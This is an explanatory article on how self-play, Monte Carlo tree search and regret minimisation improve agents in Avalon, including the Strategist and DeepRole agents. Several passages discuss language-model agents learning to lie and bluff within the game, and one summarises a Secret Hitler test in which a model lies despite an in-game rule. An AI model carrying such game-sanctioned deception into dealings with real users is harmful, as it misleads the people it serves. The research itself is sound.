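# Self-play and tree search for improving language agents in Avalon and similar hidden-role games

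## The game and what an agent has to do in it

The Resistance: Avalon is a card game for five to ten players in which a minority secretly works against the rest. Don Eskridge adapted it from his earlier game The Resistance, adding an Arthurian theme and extra roles, and released it in 2012. Like Mafia and Werewolf, it is a hidden-role game, so players have to infer who is on which side.

AI researchers use Avalon to study language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read the record of a game and choose what to do and say. Such agents can improve by playing simulated games against copies of themselves (self-play) and by examining possible continuations before they move (tree search). Both methods have worked well in chess and Go, where the two players see the whole board and don't need to talk, but in Avalon the most important facts are hidden and much of the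 play is conversation.

### Roles and rules

Each player receives a secret role on one of two sides, Good or Evil, and Good has more players. A Servant is a Good player who knows nothing about anyone else. Merlin is also Good and knows which players are Evil. The Minion and the Assassin are Evil and know each other, but they don't know which Good player is Merlin.

| Players | Good | Evil | Team size for quests 1 to 5 |
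|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Merlin, 2 Servants | Assassin, Minion | 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 |
| 6 | Merlin, 3 Servants | Assassin, Minion | 2, 3, 4, 3, 4 |

*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used the six-player line-up described here when its self-improving agent played against people. Other researchers use different roles. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), also with six players, keeps Merlin and two Servants but adds Percival, a Good player who sees two candidates for Merlin. Its Evil players are Morgana, who appears to Percival as Merlin, and Mordred, whom Merlin cannot see. Two results for "six-player Avalon" may therefore come from rather different games.

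The game lasts at most five quests. For each quest, a leader proposes a team of the required size, and the players discuss whom to trust. Everyone then votes openly and at the same time. If more than half approve the team, it goes on the quest. Otherwise, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team.

Each member of an approved team secretly plays a Success or a Fail card. Someone shuffles the cards before turning them over, so the players learn how many Fails were played but not who played them. One Fail is enough for the quest to fail, except that the fourth quest requires two in games with seven or more players. Under the Avalon rules in Dized's *Support or sabotage*, Good players must play Success, while Evil players may play either card.

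Evil wins as soon as three quests fail. If three succeed, the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin. Evil wins if the guess is correct, and Good wins otherwise.

Software versions of the game differ in what happens when players keep rejecting teams. Under *The Resistance rulebook*, the spies (the Evil side) win if five teams in a row are rejected on one quest. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) kept that rule for DeepRole, an agent that plays without language. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the fifth team go ahead without a vote, so an Evil player who leads the fifth proposal can join the quest without anyone's consent.

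### One round with five players

Suppose Alice is Merlin, Bob and Charlie are Servants, Diana is the Minion and Eve is the Assassin. The first quest needs two people. Bob is the leader and proposes himself and Diana.

Diana says that a small team is a fair test, and Eve agrees. Alice asks why Bob chose Diana but doesn't pursue the question. Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve vote for the team and Alice votes against it, so the team goes on the quest. Its two members play one Success card and one Fail card.

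The result proves that at least one of Bob and Diana is Evil. Bob knows that he played Success, so he can be certain that Diana is Evil. Charlie knows only that he himself is Good. Before the quest, he faced six possible Evil pairs among the other four players, and the Fail rules out only Alice and Eve. If he treats the remaining five pairs as equally likely, the chance that Bob is Evil rises from 1/2 to 3/5. The chance for Diana rises by the same amount, so Charlie suspects them equally, even though Bob is Good and Diana is the Minion. For Alice and Eve, the chance falls to 2/5 each.

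The rest of the round gives weak evidence at best. Eve voted for a team that failed, but so did Charlie. Alice's lone rejection looks like good judgement, but she could be Merlin, a cautious Servant, or an Evil player who saw that the vote would pass anyway and wanted credit for opposing it.

Bob and Diana now accuse each other in much the same words, and Charlie cannot tell by logic alone which accusation is honest. The sample discussion in *AVCORP* (2026), which uses a simplified Avalon without Merlin or the Assassin, is similar. After a two-person quest fails, one Good player accuses an Evil player, who deflects. A second Good player is unsure, and the other Evil player talks up what they will do as a future leader.

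If Diana had played Success, the quest would have passed and Charlie could not have ruled out any of the six pairs. A successful quest never proves that its members are Good, because Evil players may play Success to hide their allegiance. Ellawela notes that human players call this tactic the "sleeper agent".

### Why both sides have to conceal

The table of team sizes shows why Evil players must hide their roles. The largest quest team is three people in a five-player game and four in a six-player game, which matches the number of Good players in each. Good players also hold a strict majority of the votes. If they all knew who was Evil, they could fill every quest themselves and vote down any other team. Evil players can sabotage quests only while enough Good players mistake them for allies, and every Fail card reduces that trust. After Diana played one, Bob distrusted her for the rest of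 the game.

Merlin has the opposite problem. Alice, as Merlin, could announce after the deal that Diana and Eve are Evil. If the Servants believed her, Good would probably win three quests, but Eve would then name Alice as Merlin. If Alice says nothing, the Servants have only the kind of evidence Charlie had. So she has to steer the group towards good teams while passing for a Servant who guesses well. An Assassin who has learned nothing picks Merlin one time in three with five players and one time in four with six, and anything Merlin gives away raises those odds.

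Merlin can reveal his role by identifying the Evil players too early. *AvalonBench* describes a player who works out the exact Evil pair from one failed quest and the votes on it. The Assassin correctly concludes that this player is Merlin, because no Servant could be so accurate. Servants, who have no secret of their own to protect, therefore often pretend to have inside knowledge so that the Assassin has more than one candidate.

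*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a mathematical study of such games in general, treats communication as the main difficulty. Good players want to share what they know only with their teammates, but they do not know who their teammates are. A password known only to Good players would solve this problem. However, players cannot agree on one before the deal without future Evil players hearing it, and after the deal all talk in Avalon is public.

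### Lying is within the rules

A fundamental rule in the rulebook is that "players may say anything that they want". Researchers give their agents the same freedom. Light and colleagues wrote in the rules prompt for Strategist that players "will, can, and should lie to achieve their goals". Ellawela prompts Evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy, and Merlin to guide the team subtly.

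An agent that lies about its role in Avalon is playing the game as instructed, so the lie alone is not evidence that the model is disposed to deceive. A bluff at poker, similarly, is not evidence that a person is dishonest in business. Nor is an agent honest just because it reveals its role. In the 2023 *AvalonBench* games, Evil players running on GPT-3.5, a weak model, played badly and often revealed their side in discussion, although they were instructed not to. One Assassin recommended a teammate for being loyal to Evil.

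*The Secret Agenda* (2025) adapts the hidden-role game Secret Hitler into a scripted game in which a model plays the secret leader of the Fascist side and the other players demand to know its alignment. A law in the game forbids lying, but nobody enforces it, and the incoming president can pardon offenders. Because a lie in this game breaks a stated rule, an observer can learn somewhat more from it than from a lie in Avalon. But lying is still the easiest way for the model to win in its role, and the test does not separate the influence of the role from that of the rule.

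### What an agent computes, and what can improve

An *information set* is a set of game states that a player cannot tell apart. There are 60 ways to deal the roles among five players. At the start, Charlie, a Servant, cannot tell which of 24 possible deals is the real one. Eve, who is Evil, has three possibilities, one for each Good player who might be Merlin. Alice, who is Merlin, has two, since she knows which two players are Evil but not which of them is the Assassin. An agent playing as Charlie has to choose the same move in all 24 cases because it cannot tell them apart.

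A *belief* is a player's set of probabilities over the others' hidden roles. After the first vote, Eve knows that Alice rejected a bad team while Bob and Charlie approved it, because she knows that Diana is Evil. Suppose, for illustration, that Merlin rejects such a team nine times in ten and a Servant three times in ten. Starting from equal chances that each of the three is Merlin, Eve multiplies the probabilities of their votes under each possibility and gets odds of 21 to 1 to 1. Because Alice voted honestly, Eve's belief that Alice is Merlin rises from 33% to 91%.

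*Tree search* means working through possible continuations before choosing a move. Diana, holding her two cards, can play Fail, which wins the quest but exposes her to Bob, or Success, which gives Good a point but may get her onto the three-person quest that follows. A search program repeatedly simulates what the others might do after each card. Monte Carlo tree search, the usual variant, runs more simulations on the branches that have looked promising so far.

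Few searches can follow every branch to the end of the game, so the program needs a way to judge a position where it stops. A *value heuristic* is a function that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given state. A crude one for Avalon might count successful and failed quests. It would greatly overestimate Good's chances in a game where Good has just completed its third quest and Eve is 91% sure who Merlin is. If her belief is accurate, Good's chance of winning is about 9%.

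*Self-play* generates games that an agent can learn from, so nobody has to collect games played by people. One agent, or several versions of it, fills all five seats, and each seat receives only the private information for its role. The copy playing Merlin tries to hint, the copy playing the Assassin tries to spot the hints, and the finished game provides a record from every player's point of view.

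Researchers can use such records to change an agent's moves, its speech or the weights of its language model. A program can list and search the possible moves because there are few of them. In a five-player game, a leader chooses among ten possible two-person teams, a voter between two options, and a player on a quest between two cards. Speech can't be listed this way, so Strategist improves it through a dialogue guide, a worksheet of questions that the agent answers privately before it speaks. Strategist works on moves and speech separately and then combines them. Neither part changes the model's weights, and anyone can read the resulting strategy or remove it.

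Reinforcement fine-tuning rewards a model's own outputs and adjusts its weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a closed loop in which the agents play, the program records the full game, training updates the model, and the updated agents play again. The model retains what it learns after the game ends, even when it is given another task.

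### Why Avalon is hard for these methods

Hidden information makes the game enormous. Serrino and colleagues calculated that five-player Avalon has at least 10^56 information sets, not counting conversation, compared with about 10^14 in two-player limit poker. Hidden information also builds up during play, because on every quest players take secret actions that the others must deduce. In poker, the cards are hidden but every bet is public.

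The number of players also makes these games difficult. The self-play algorithm behind the strongest poker programs provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the proof does not extend to three or more players. Carminati and colleagues explain that even the usual notion of equilibrium is too weak here, because it requires only that no single player could do better by changing strategy alone. A team can meet that condition while following a joint plan much worse than another one available to it. In a six-player game, an agent's result also depends on five other players, and Light and colleagues found that feedback on a strategy gets noisier as the number of players grows.

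Open-ended discussion cannot go into a search tree the way votes can. Even with a limit of two sentences a turn, a player could say too many things to list, and the effect of each depends on who is listening. A five-player game can also run to about 5,000 words of discussion, according to *AvalonBench*, and all of it may affect a later vote.

Finally, the only feedback from the game is a win or a loss at the end. Zhang and colleagues call this signal sparse and entangled, since it mixes how well an agent read the others, what it said, how it voted and how everyone else responded. Alice might guide her team perfectly and lose to a lucky guess by Eve, while Charlie might trust the wrong person throughout and win because Eve wrongly guessed Bob. A learning method that uses only the results would penalize Alice's play and reward Charlie's, and it takes many games for such luck to average out.

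## Choosing a move by tree search when roles are hidden

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) runs a limited number of simulations to choose each move. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to two 2006 papers on computer Go, where it raised programs from an average amateur level to an advanced one.

In basic tree search, the program starts each simulation from the current position and follows moves it has tried before, usually choosing those with good results but sometimes ones it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position and plays random moves until the game ends. It then uses the result to update the average for every move along the path. The program can stop at any time and play the move with the best average.

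In Avalon, the program doesn't know the current position because it doesn't know the roles. The usual remedy is to guess them afresh for each simulation, which researchers call *determinization*. When Charlie, the Servant from the five-player example, has to propose a team, the search runs as follows:

1. Draw a role assignment from Charlie's beliefs. Diana and Eve might be Evil in this draw, with Alice as Merlin.
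2. Simulate moves for all five players under that assignment: a proposal, the votes and the quest cards.
3. On reaching a new position, stop and score it with the value heuristic.
4. Pass the score back and update the average of every move on the path.
5. Repeat with a new draw until the budget runs out, then choose the move with the best average.

The difficulty lies in how much the simulated players know once the program has drawn the roles.

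### Two faults in the simplest version

The simplest version builds a separate tree for each draw, searches it as if everyone could see all the roles, and then combines the results. This goes wrong in Charlie's position after the failed first quest. Five Evil pairs are still possible and, as far as he can tell, equally likely. He is the next leader and needs a team of three. For each pair, the only team without an Evil player is Charlie and the two other Good players.

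Charlie has to name one team without knowing which pair is real, so he has at most one chance in five of naming the clean one. A search that treats all roles as known finds the clean team in every draw, so it values Charlie's turn as leader as if he were certain to pick correctly. Researchers call this error *strategy fusion*, because the search combines five plans, one for each pair, into a single plan that Charlie cannot carry out. The same error means the search gives no value to evidence, such as a quest that would show whether Bob is Evil, because in each simulation Charlie will know Bob's role on his next turn.

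The other fault is that the search misses the benefit of hiding one's role. When Diana, the Minion, searches, she knows her own role, so she is Evil in every draw. The simulated Good players therefore learn only from games in which she is Evil, and they learn to keep her off quests whether she played Success or Fail on the last one. In the real game, Bob and Charlie might go on trusting Diana if she plays Success, but this advantage never appears in the search results.

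*Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty* (Whitehouse, 2014), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, describes this as assuming a cheating opponent, one who sees everything. The assumption does little harm in card games such as Spades, where a player can often find a line of play that wins whatever the others know. It does more harm in games where nobody can beat such an opponent, because every move then looks like a loss and the program picks more or less at random.

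Whitehouse observed the effect in a game where two players try to make four in a row on a 4-by-4 board without seeing each other's pieces. Beyond about 1.5 seconds per move, extra time made his programs weaker relative to a face-up search, because they searched enough of the game to wrongly evaluate their positions as lost.

Redrawing Diana's own role along with everyone else's is not enough to solve the problem, because she would then plan as if she were going to forget after the current turn that she is Evil.

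### Searching over information sets

Information-set MCTS deals with strategy fusion by making each position in the tree stand for a whole information set of the player to move. Each simulation still draws one role assignment, but the results from all the draws go into the same averages. When Charlie considers the team of himself, Alice and Bob, the program averages the simulations in which that team is clean together with those in which it is not. It therefore gets one value for the team and has to choose one team for all five pairs.

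A search with a single tree models the game only from the searching player's point of view. Whitehouse's multi-observer version builds a separate tree for each player and moves down all of them in parallel, so that simulated opponents don't react to moves they could not have seen. For hidden-role games, he gave each player a separate tree for every role assignment that matters to that player. If Diana could be either a Minion or a loyal player, the search keeps separate statistics for each role, and her simulated policy can differ between them. Learning is slower because each simulation updates only some of the trees.

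The benefits of multi-observer search depend on the game and the time available. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a two-player board game with hidden pieces, it was slightly weaker than face-up search with one second per move but clearly stronger with three seconds or more, even though it ran only about a third as many simulations per second.

*Competing in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2020) applied the single-tree version to Secret Hitler, where it played about as well as simpler rule-based agents. Pooling the averages stops the searching player from using information he won't have in the real game, but simulated opponents can still use information about that player that real opponents won't have.

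This leak is especially severe in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A program that draws the hidden cards once and keeps them fixed lets its simulated partners play as if they could see their own hands. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, prevented the leak by redrawing the hidden cards during a simulation. His program won a 2018 Hanabi competition. It had 40 milliseconds per move, so he replaced full simulations with a learned function that scores the positions where the search stops. Strategist uses its value heuristic for the same purpose.

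### How bluffing can emerge from search

Whitehouse tried to make his agents bluff in The Resistance, which is Avalon without Merlin or the Assassin. The agents could not talk, so they could mislead one another only through the teams they proposed, their votes and their quest cards. In 2015 he and his supervisors, Peter Cowling and Edward Powley, published a paper on this, *Emergent Bluffing and Inference with Monte Carlo Tree Search*.

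His method runs some simulations with role assignments that the searching player knows to be false but that opponents still consider possible, which he calls *self-determinizations*. When Diana searches, some simulations make her loyal and someone else a spy. The results count toward the simulated opponents' averages but not toward those for Diana's own decision, so the opponents have to find moves that work whether Diana is loyal or not. Opponents who are unsure about Diana can be misled, which makes playing Success worthwhile for her.

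The program therefore keeps two sets of beliefs. One contains what Diana knows, including who the two spies are. The other contains what an outside observer could have worked out from the play so far, and the program draws the false assignments from this second set.

A bluff matters only if the other side draws conclusions from moves, so Whitehouse also gave the loyal players a way to do so. During each search, the program counts how often each possible pair of spies was in force when a simulated player made a particular move. When the real player makes that move, the program shifts its beliefs towards those counts. The size of the shift depends on *w*, the share of all simulations that passed through the move:

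new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × the pair's share of the simulations through that move

Suppose Charlie gives a pair of players a 10% chance of being the spies. If 30% of the simulations passed through the move he just saw, and the pair were the spies in 20% of those, his new belief is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. Moves that the search rarely tried change his beliefs very little.

Whitehouse tested the methods in five-player games with two spies, playing 1,000 games for each pairing of methods. He also tried them in Scotland Yard, a board game in which a team of seekers hunts Mr X, whose location is hidden for most of the game. The table shows how often the hiding side won.

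| Method used by the hiding side | Do opponents infer from moves? | Spies' wins, The Resistance | Mr X's wins, Scotland Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | No | 71.7% | 21.8% |
| Ordinary search | Yes | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| All draws from the outsider's beliefs | Yes | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| Half from the outsider's beliefs, then half true | Yes | 11.9% | 19.2% |
| The same, with opponents' statistics frozen for the true half | Yes | 9.0% | 14.6% |
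| Half and half, plus a rule for choosing bluffs | Yes | 37.0% | 14.9% |

Inference cut the win rate of ordinary spies by 66 percentage points. The best method recovered a little under half of that by combining search with a final step that Whitehouse wrote into the program. This step collects all the moves that score within one standard deviation of the best one, then plays whichever of them the search favoured most often across all the roles the player might have. Diana therefore plays what she would probably play if she were loyal, provided that move scores nearly as well as her best one.

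Without the rule, bluffing that emerged from the search had a much smaller effect at this budget. The self-determinizing spies also had 40,000 simulations per decision, while the ordinary spy had 20,000. In another experiment, Whitehouse kept the total at 40,000 and varied only the share used on false assignments. Spies that used none won 7.2% of games, and those that used between three-eighths and seven-eighths won 13% to 14%.

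The results changed when he allowed far more simulations. Between 5,000 and 200,000 per decision, spies with the bluffing rule did much better than the others. Above 200,000, they were overtaken by spies that had no such rule and split their draws half and half. This is the best evidence in the thesis that search can discover bluffing by itself, but it required a lot of computation at the time. A million simulations took about ten seconds per decision and about a gigabyte of memory.

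Across 250 games, Whitehouse also tracked the probability that the loyal players assigned to the actual pair of spies. This probability was typically lower when spies used the bluffing rule, and it never reached 100% after the first quest. The spies also won many games on the last quest, which they never did without bluffing.

The results were different in Scotland Yard, where drawing false locations for Mr X recovered most of what he lost to inference, but the bluffing rule barely helped. Whitehouse suggests that the game has too many moves for the search to judge them well, so a rule that allows slightly inferior moves may let in bad ones. Hiding is also a different task, because a spy wants to be taken for loyal, while Mr X mostly wants to leave the detectives with as many possible locations as he can.

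Whitehouse tested inference in Saboteur, a card game in which some of the miners secretly work against the rest. Inference raised a player's win rate to 54.9% (±3.2 points), from the 50% expected of evenly matched players. He didn't test bluffing because there was so little inference for a bluff to counter.

All these programs played against near copies of themselves. Loyal players modeled spies as running the same kind of search, which probably made an ordinary spy much easier to identify than a human one. The experiments show how Evil players might learn to pass as Good, but The Resistance has no Merlin, so they don't show how a Good player who knows who is Evil might learn to hide that knowledge.

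### Strategist's planner

Light and colleagues had to combine this kind of search with conversation. Asking a language model to choose every simulated move would take far too much computation, since each player makes at least 20 moves per game of Avalon and a search would simulate many games. Strategist therefore keeps the language model out of the simulations. Its value heuristic is a short Python function that runs very quickly, which the model wrote beforehand and revised through self-play. The model is used only before the search, to read the discussion, and after it, to write the speech.

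Before each decision, a *dialogue analyser* gives the language model the current discussion, a summary of earlier ones, the record of quests and votes, and the player's private information and previous beliefs. The model returns updated beliefs, which are the probabilities that each player is Evil and that each player is Merlin. It also predicts what everyone will do next, such as how they will vote.

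The planner needs complete role assignments, so it builds them from these separate probabilities. It uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing from a distribution when exact probabilities are hard to calculate but the relative probability of two cases is easy to calculate. The sampler starts with some assignment and proposes a small change, such as swapping two players' roles. It always accepts a change to a more probable assignment. If the new assignment is only two-thirds as probable as the old one, it accepts the change two times in three and otherwise keeps the old one. Over many steps, each assignment appears in proportion to its probability.

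However, separate probabilities for each player lose information. After the failed quest, Charlie gives Bob and Diana each a 3/5 chance of being Evil, and Alice and Eve each a 2/5 chance. Those four numbers leave out the fact that at least one of Bob and Diana must be Evil. A sampler that treated them as independent would draw the impossible pair of Alice and Eve about 7% of the time. Even if a check against the quest record removed that pair, the sampler would draw Bob and Diana together 36% of the time instead of the correct 20%. Light and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would give a probability to each combination of players.

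### How the planner scores a move

After the planner draws a role assignment, it simulates the next step using the analyser's predicted votes. Suppose the discussion has turned Alice and Bob against Diana. The analyser can predict that they will reject any team that includes her, and simulations of such a team then continue from a rejected proposal. After that step, the simulated players follow the value heuristic, which ignores the discussion.

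Two formulas guide the simulations. The first estimates the value of a move in one particular state:

Q(s,a) = [N(s,a) × Qₑ(s,a) + α × Q̂(s,a)] ÷ [N(s,a) + α]

The second decides which moves to explore, and Light and colleagues call it the information-set PUCT formula, for "polynomial upper confidence trees":

PUCT(I,a) = the sum, over all states s in I, of π(s|I) × [Q(s,a) + C × P(s,a) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s,a))]

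| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | One complete state of the game, including everybody's hidden role |
| a | A possible move, such as proposing a certain team |
| I | The information set of the player to move |
| N(s,a) | How many simulations have taken move a in state s |
| N(s) | How many simulations have taken any move in state s |
| Qₑ(s,a) | The average result of the simulations that took move a in state s |
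| Q̂(s,a) | The value heuristic's estimate for the move, before any simulation |
| α | How many simulations the heuristic's estimate counts for, often 1 |
| Q(s,a) | The combined estimate |
| π(s\|I) | The probability of state s given the player's beliefs, which the planner approximates by the share of simulations that passed through s |
| P(s,a) | The prior probability of choosing move a in state s |
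| C | A constant that sets how strongly the search favours neglected moves |

The first formula treats the heuristic's estimate as α extra simulations. Suppose the heuristic gives a move 0.8, and three simulations of it have averaged 0.4. With α = 1, the combined estimate is (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The heuristic has less effect as simulations accumulate. If another 27 also averaged 0.4, the estimate would fall to 0.41.

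The second formula adds a bonus to each estimate. The bonus grows as the search visits the state and shrinks as it tries the move, so the search becomes more likely to choose a move it has rarely tried.

Suppose that after the discussion, Charlie sees only two likely Evil pairs, Diana and Eve or Bob and Eve. He is choosing whether to add Bob or Diana to a team with himself and Alice for the second quest. Each team has no Evil players under one pair and includes one under the other. The example uses figures from an Avalon heuristic published by Light and colleagues, which gives Good an 80% chance when the proposed team has no Evil players and a 20% chance when it does.

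Four of the first six simulations drew Diana and Eve as the Evil pair and two drew Bob and Eve, so the planner gives the pairs weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The example sets C at 1 and P at 1/2 for both teams.

| Proposed team | If Diana and Eve are Evil | If Bob and Eve are Evil | Weighted estimate | Bonus | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, Alice, Bob | 3 simulations averaging 0.4, heuristic 0.8: estimate 0.5 | 1 simulation at 0.2, heuristic 0.2: estimate 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
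| Charlie, Alice, Diana | 1 simulation at 0.2, heuristic 0.2: estimate 0.2 | 1 simulation at 0.6, heuristic 0.8: estimate 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

If the search stopped here, Charlie would propose the team with Bob, which has the better estimate. If it continued, it would try the team with Diana next, because it has simulated that team only twice.

The table also shows how much strategy fusion inflates a position's value. A face-up search would choose the team with Bob when Diana and Eve are Evil and the team with Diana when Bob and Eve are Evil, so it would value Charlie's position at 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.7, or about 0.57. Charlie doesn't know which pair is Evil, and has no choice worth more than 0.40.

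The search produces an intended move, and a language model then writes the speech to support it. In one of Light and colleagues' examples, Merlin is Player 0 and wants a team of Players 0 and 1. The program gives the language model this team, and the model writes a speech in favour of it. The search never compares possible speeches, so it cannot favour a proposal for being easier to argue for convincingly.

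### What the planner can represent about being found out

The planner can respond to existing suspicion. If Charlie has just accused Diana, the analyser can predict that he will vote against her, and her planner can look for a move that succeeds anyway. But this prediction covers only the next step. The beliefs Light and colleagues describe are about other players' roles and don't include what those players believe about the agent.

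The search doesn't supply the missing part either. Alice knows she is Merlin, so her planner draws only role assignments in which she is Merlin. The PUCT formula averages over the states in an opponent's information set, but only those the search has reached. So if a simulation gets as far as the Assassin's guess, the simulated Eve has seen only games in which Alice is Merlin, and she will learn to name Alice however carefully Alice has played. Eve is then the cheating opponent Whitehouse describes, and Alice has no reason to prefer a guarded vote to a revealing one.

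Most simulations stop earlier, when the value heuristic scores the position. A heuristic could make up for the fault by lowering Good's score when Merlin's record looks too good, but the one quoted above doesn't. It gives Good a 90% chance once three quests have succeeded. When the Assassin is about to guess, it gives Good 10% if the Assassin was on the last quest team and 90% otherwise. It would return the same value whether Eve was 91% sure that Alice was Merlin, as in the earlier example, or had no idea. Light and colleagues print this heuristic to illustrate a single round of revision, so their final heuristics may be better.

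The planner also cannot evaluate a lie whose benefit comes two quests later, because its simulated players no longer take speech into account after the next step. If Strategist hides Merlin well, the reason is probably its dialogue guide or randomness in its votes, since its search has little ability to value secrecy.

To remedy this, Alice's planner could borrow from Whitehouse's method and use some of its simulations on deals in which she is a Servant and somebody else is Merlin, so that the simulated Eve has to guess. At the start of a five-player game, Eve has only three deals to consider, so hiding from her should take fairly few simulations. Diana would need more to hide from Charlie, who starts with 24 possible deals. Regret minimisation, an alternative to this kind of search, accounts from the outset for what opponents could believe.

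### Whether more search helps

Light and colleagues tested the effect of a larger search budget in the Game of Pure Strategy (GOPS), a two-player card game. Both players start with the same cards, numbered 1 to 5 or 1 to 6 in these experiments. Each round, someone turns over a prize card and both players bid one card at the same time. The higher bid wins the prize, and the player with the most points at the end wins the game. GOPS has no hidden roles or discussion, and the only thing a player doesn't know about the opponent is their current bid.

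Strategist compared the language model's first heuristic with heuristics that had gone through 20 and 40 rounds of improvement. The improved heuristics performed better and gained more from additional search. The two parts of Strategist therefore seem to reinforce each other in this game, because looking ahead is more useful when the heuristic judges positions better.

In a less favourable comparison in an appendix, search using one of the three best language-model heuristics plays against search that scores positions by playing ten random games from each. Each heuristic is tested at six budgets, giving 18 match-ups of 100 games. The player with the heuristic scores lower on average in 13 of them. The heuristic labelled best scores lower at all six budgets, by about one point on average.

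The caption doesn't specify whether a negative number means a loss, but elsewhere Light and colleagues record a 9–6 lead as 3 for the leader and −3 for the opponent. If the same convention applies here, the heuristics mostly lost to random play-outs. The caption also doesn't explain what "budget" means, and it gives both players 32 simulations although the rows list budgets from 16 to infinity. The results have no error margins and neither rise nor fall steadily as the budget grows.

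The two comparisons can both be right, because improved heuristics can beat earlier ones and still be no better than random play-outs, which are quite informative in a game of only five or six rounds. Ten play-outs take more computing than one call to a simple function, so the heuristic may still be worth using when time is short. But the appendix weakens the case that the GOPS agent is strong because of the language model's evaluation of positions rather than the search itself.

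Neither comparison shows how running more simulations would affect play in Avalon. More simulations would give Charlie a steadier estimate of which team to propose. For Alice or Diana, they would also give the simulated opponents more practice against a player whose role never changes. That kind of practice weakened the search in Whitehouse's four-in-a-row game.

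## Self-play without language: DeepRole and computed equilibria

Strategist's planner has little reason to protect Merlin, because its simulated Assassin only faces one Merlin. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) avoids this fault by working out what each player would do in every role they might hold, so opponents have to account for all the roles that could explain a move. In 2019, Serrino and colleagues used CFR to build DeepRole, which plays five-player Avalon without speaking or reading messages.

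### Learning from regret

The *regret* for an action is how much better a player would have done by choosing it, with everyone else's choices unchanged. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain this with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. If the learner plays rock and the opponent plays paper, the learner loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won a dollar instead of losing one, so its regret is 2. In the next round, the learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total positive regret.

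| Round | Learner | Opponent | Total regret for rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

These probabilities swing from round to round, and an opponent who could calculate them would exploit them. The algorithm therefore keeps their average over all rounds. If both players learn this way, their averages approach the equilibrium, in which each plays every gesture a third of the time.

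An Avalon player has many decisions to make. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a program can keep separate regrets for each information set and reduce them independently. The regret for an action at an information set is the average, over all rounds, of:

probability that the others' play leads there × (value of the action − value of the current mix)

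The probability covers the deal and the other players' choices, and is calculated as if the player had done everything possible to get there. The regret is called counterfactual because of this assumption.

Suppose Diana, the Minion, is on a two-person quest and plays Fail half the time. Evil currently wins 50% of games after she plays Fail and 60% after she plays Success, so it wins 55% with her current mix. Success is 5 points better than the mix and Fail is 5 points worse. If the others' play would put her on this quest 40% of the time, her regrets are +2 points for Success and −2 for Fail. If this is the first round, she plays Success every time in the next.

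Charlie's strategy also changes. After a successful quest, his information set includes both deals in which Diana is a Servant and deals in which she is the Minion. If the Minion usually plays Fail, a success is good evidence that Diana is loyal, so Charlie trusts her, and if she is the Minion she gains a lot by playing Success. Once the Minion always plays Success, Charlie learns nothing about Diana from a successful quest, and she gains less. CFR can therefore calculate how much the Minion gains by hiding.

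Zinkevich and colleagues proved an upper bound on average regret that halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't cover five separate players, so Serrino and colleagues had to test whether CFR would play Avalon well.

### How DeepRole chooses a move

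DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to deal the roles, based only on what all players can see. After each public event, it multiplies each deal's probability by how likely the players were to act as they did under that deal, according to the strategies CFR has computed. Because it assigns probabilities to whole deals, it preserves the links between players' roles that Strategist's separate probabilities lose.

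The multiplication treats each player independently, which causes an error after a failed quest. In deals where Bob and Diana are both Good, each would certainly have played Success, so neither player's card lowers the probability of these deals, even though the quest failed. DeepRole therefore sets the probability of any logically impossible deal to zero, which eliminates 18 of the 60 deals after Bob and Diana's failed quest. It also deduces the hidden cards under the remaining deals where it can. For example, if Bob is Good and Diana is Evil, Diana must have played the Fail.

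CFR cannot search to the end of the game from an early position, so it stops at a later proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the values there. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of successful quests, failed quests and proposal number. Each takes the leader's identity and the 60 probabilities as input and estimates Good's chance of winning under each deal. Because the probabilities are an input, a network, unlike the Strategist heuristic described earlier, can give Good a low value when the play so far suggests who Merlin is.

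Serrino and colleagues trained the networks from the end of the game backwards. For each network, they generated 120,000 random situations and solved each with 1,500 rounds of CFR. The networks for late positions then supplied the values for solving earlier ones. Training took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and used no human games. This method counts as self-play because the algorithm controls all five players, although it solves parts of the game instead of playing whole games.

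During a real game, DeepRole runs CFR again from the current position. It computes a strategy for every role it might have, then follows the one for its actual role.

### Results against programs and people

Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole with five other programs: a random player, a hand-written player that uses logical deduction, a CFR player trained on a simplified version of the game, and two kinds of information-set MCTS. They filled four seats with different mixtures of agents and tested whether DeepRole or the rival program won more often in the fifth. They simulated more than 20,000 games for each mixture. DeepRole won more often whenever at least two of the other four players were also DeepRole agents, and in most of the remaining cases. Its advantage may come partly from having partners that play as its calculations assume.

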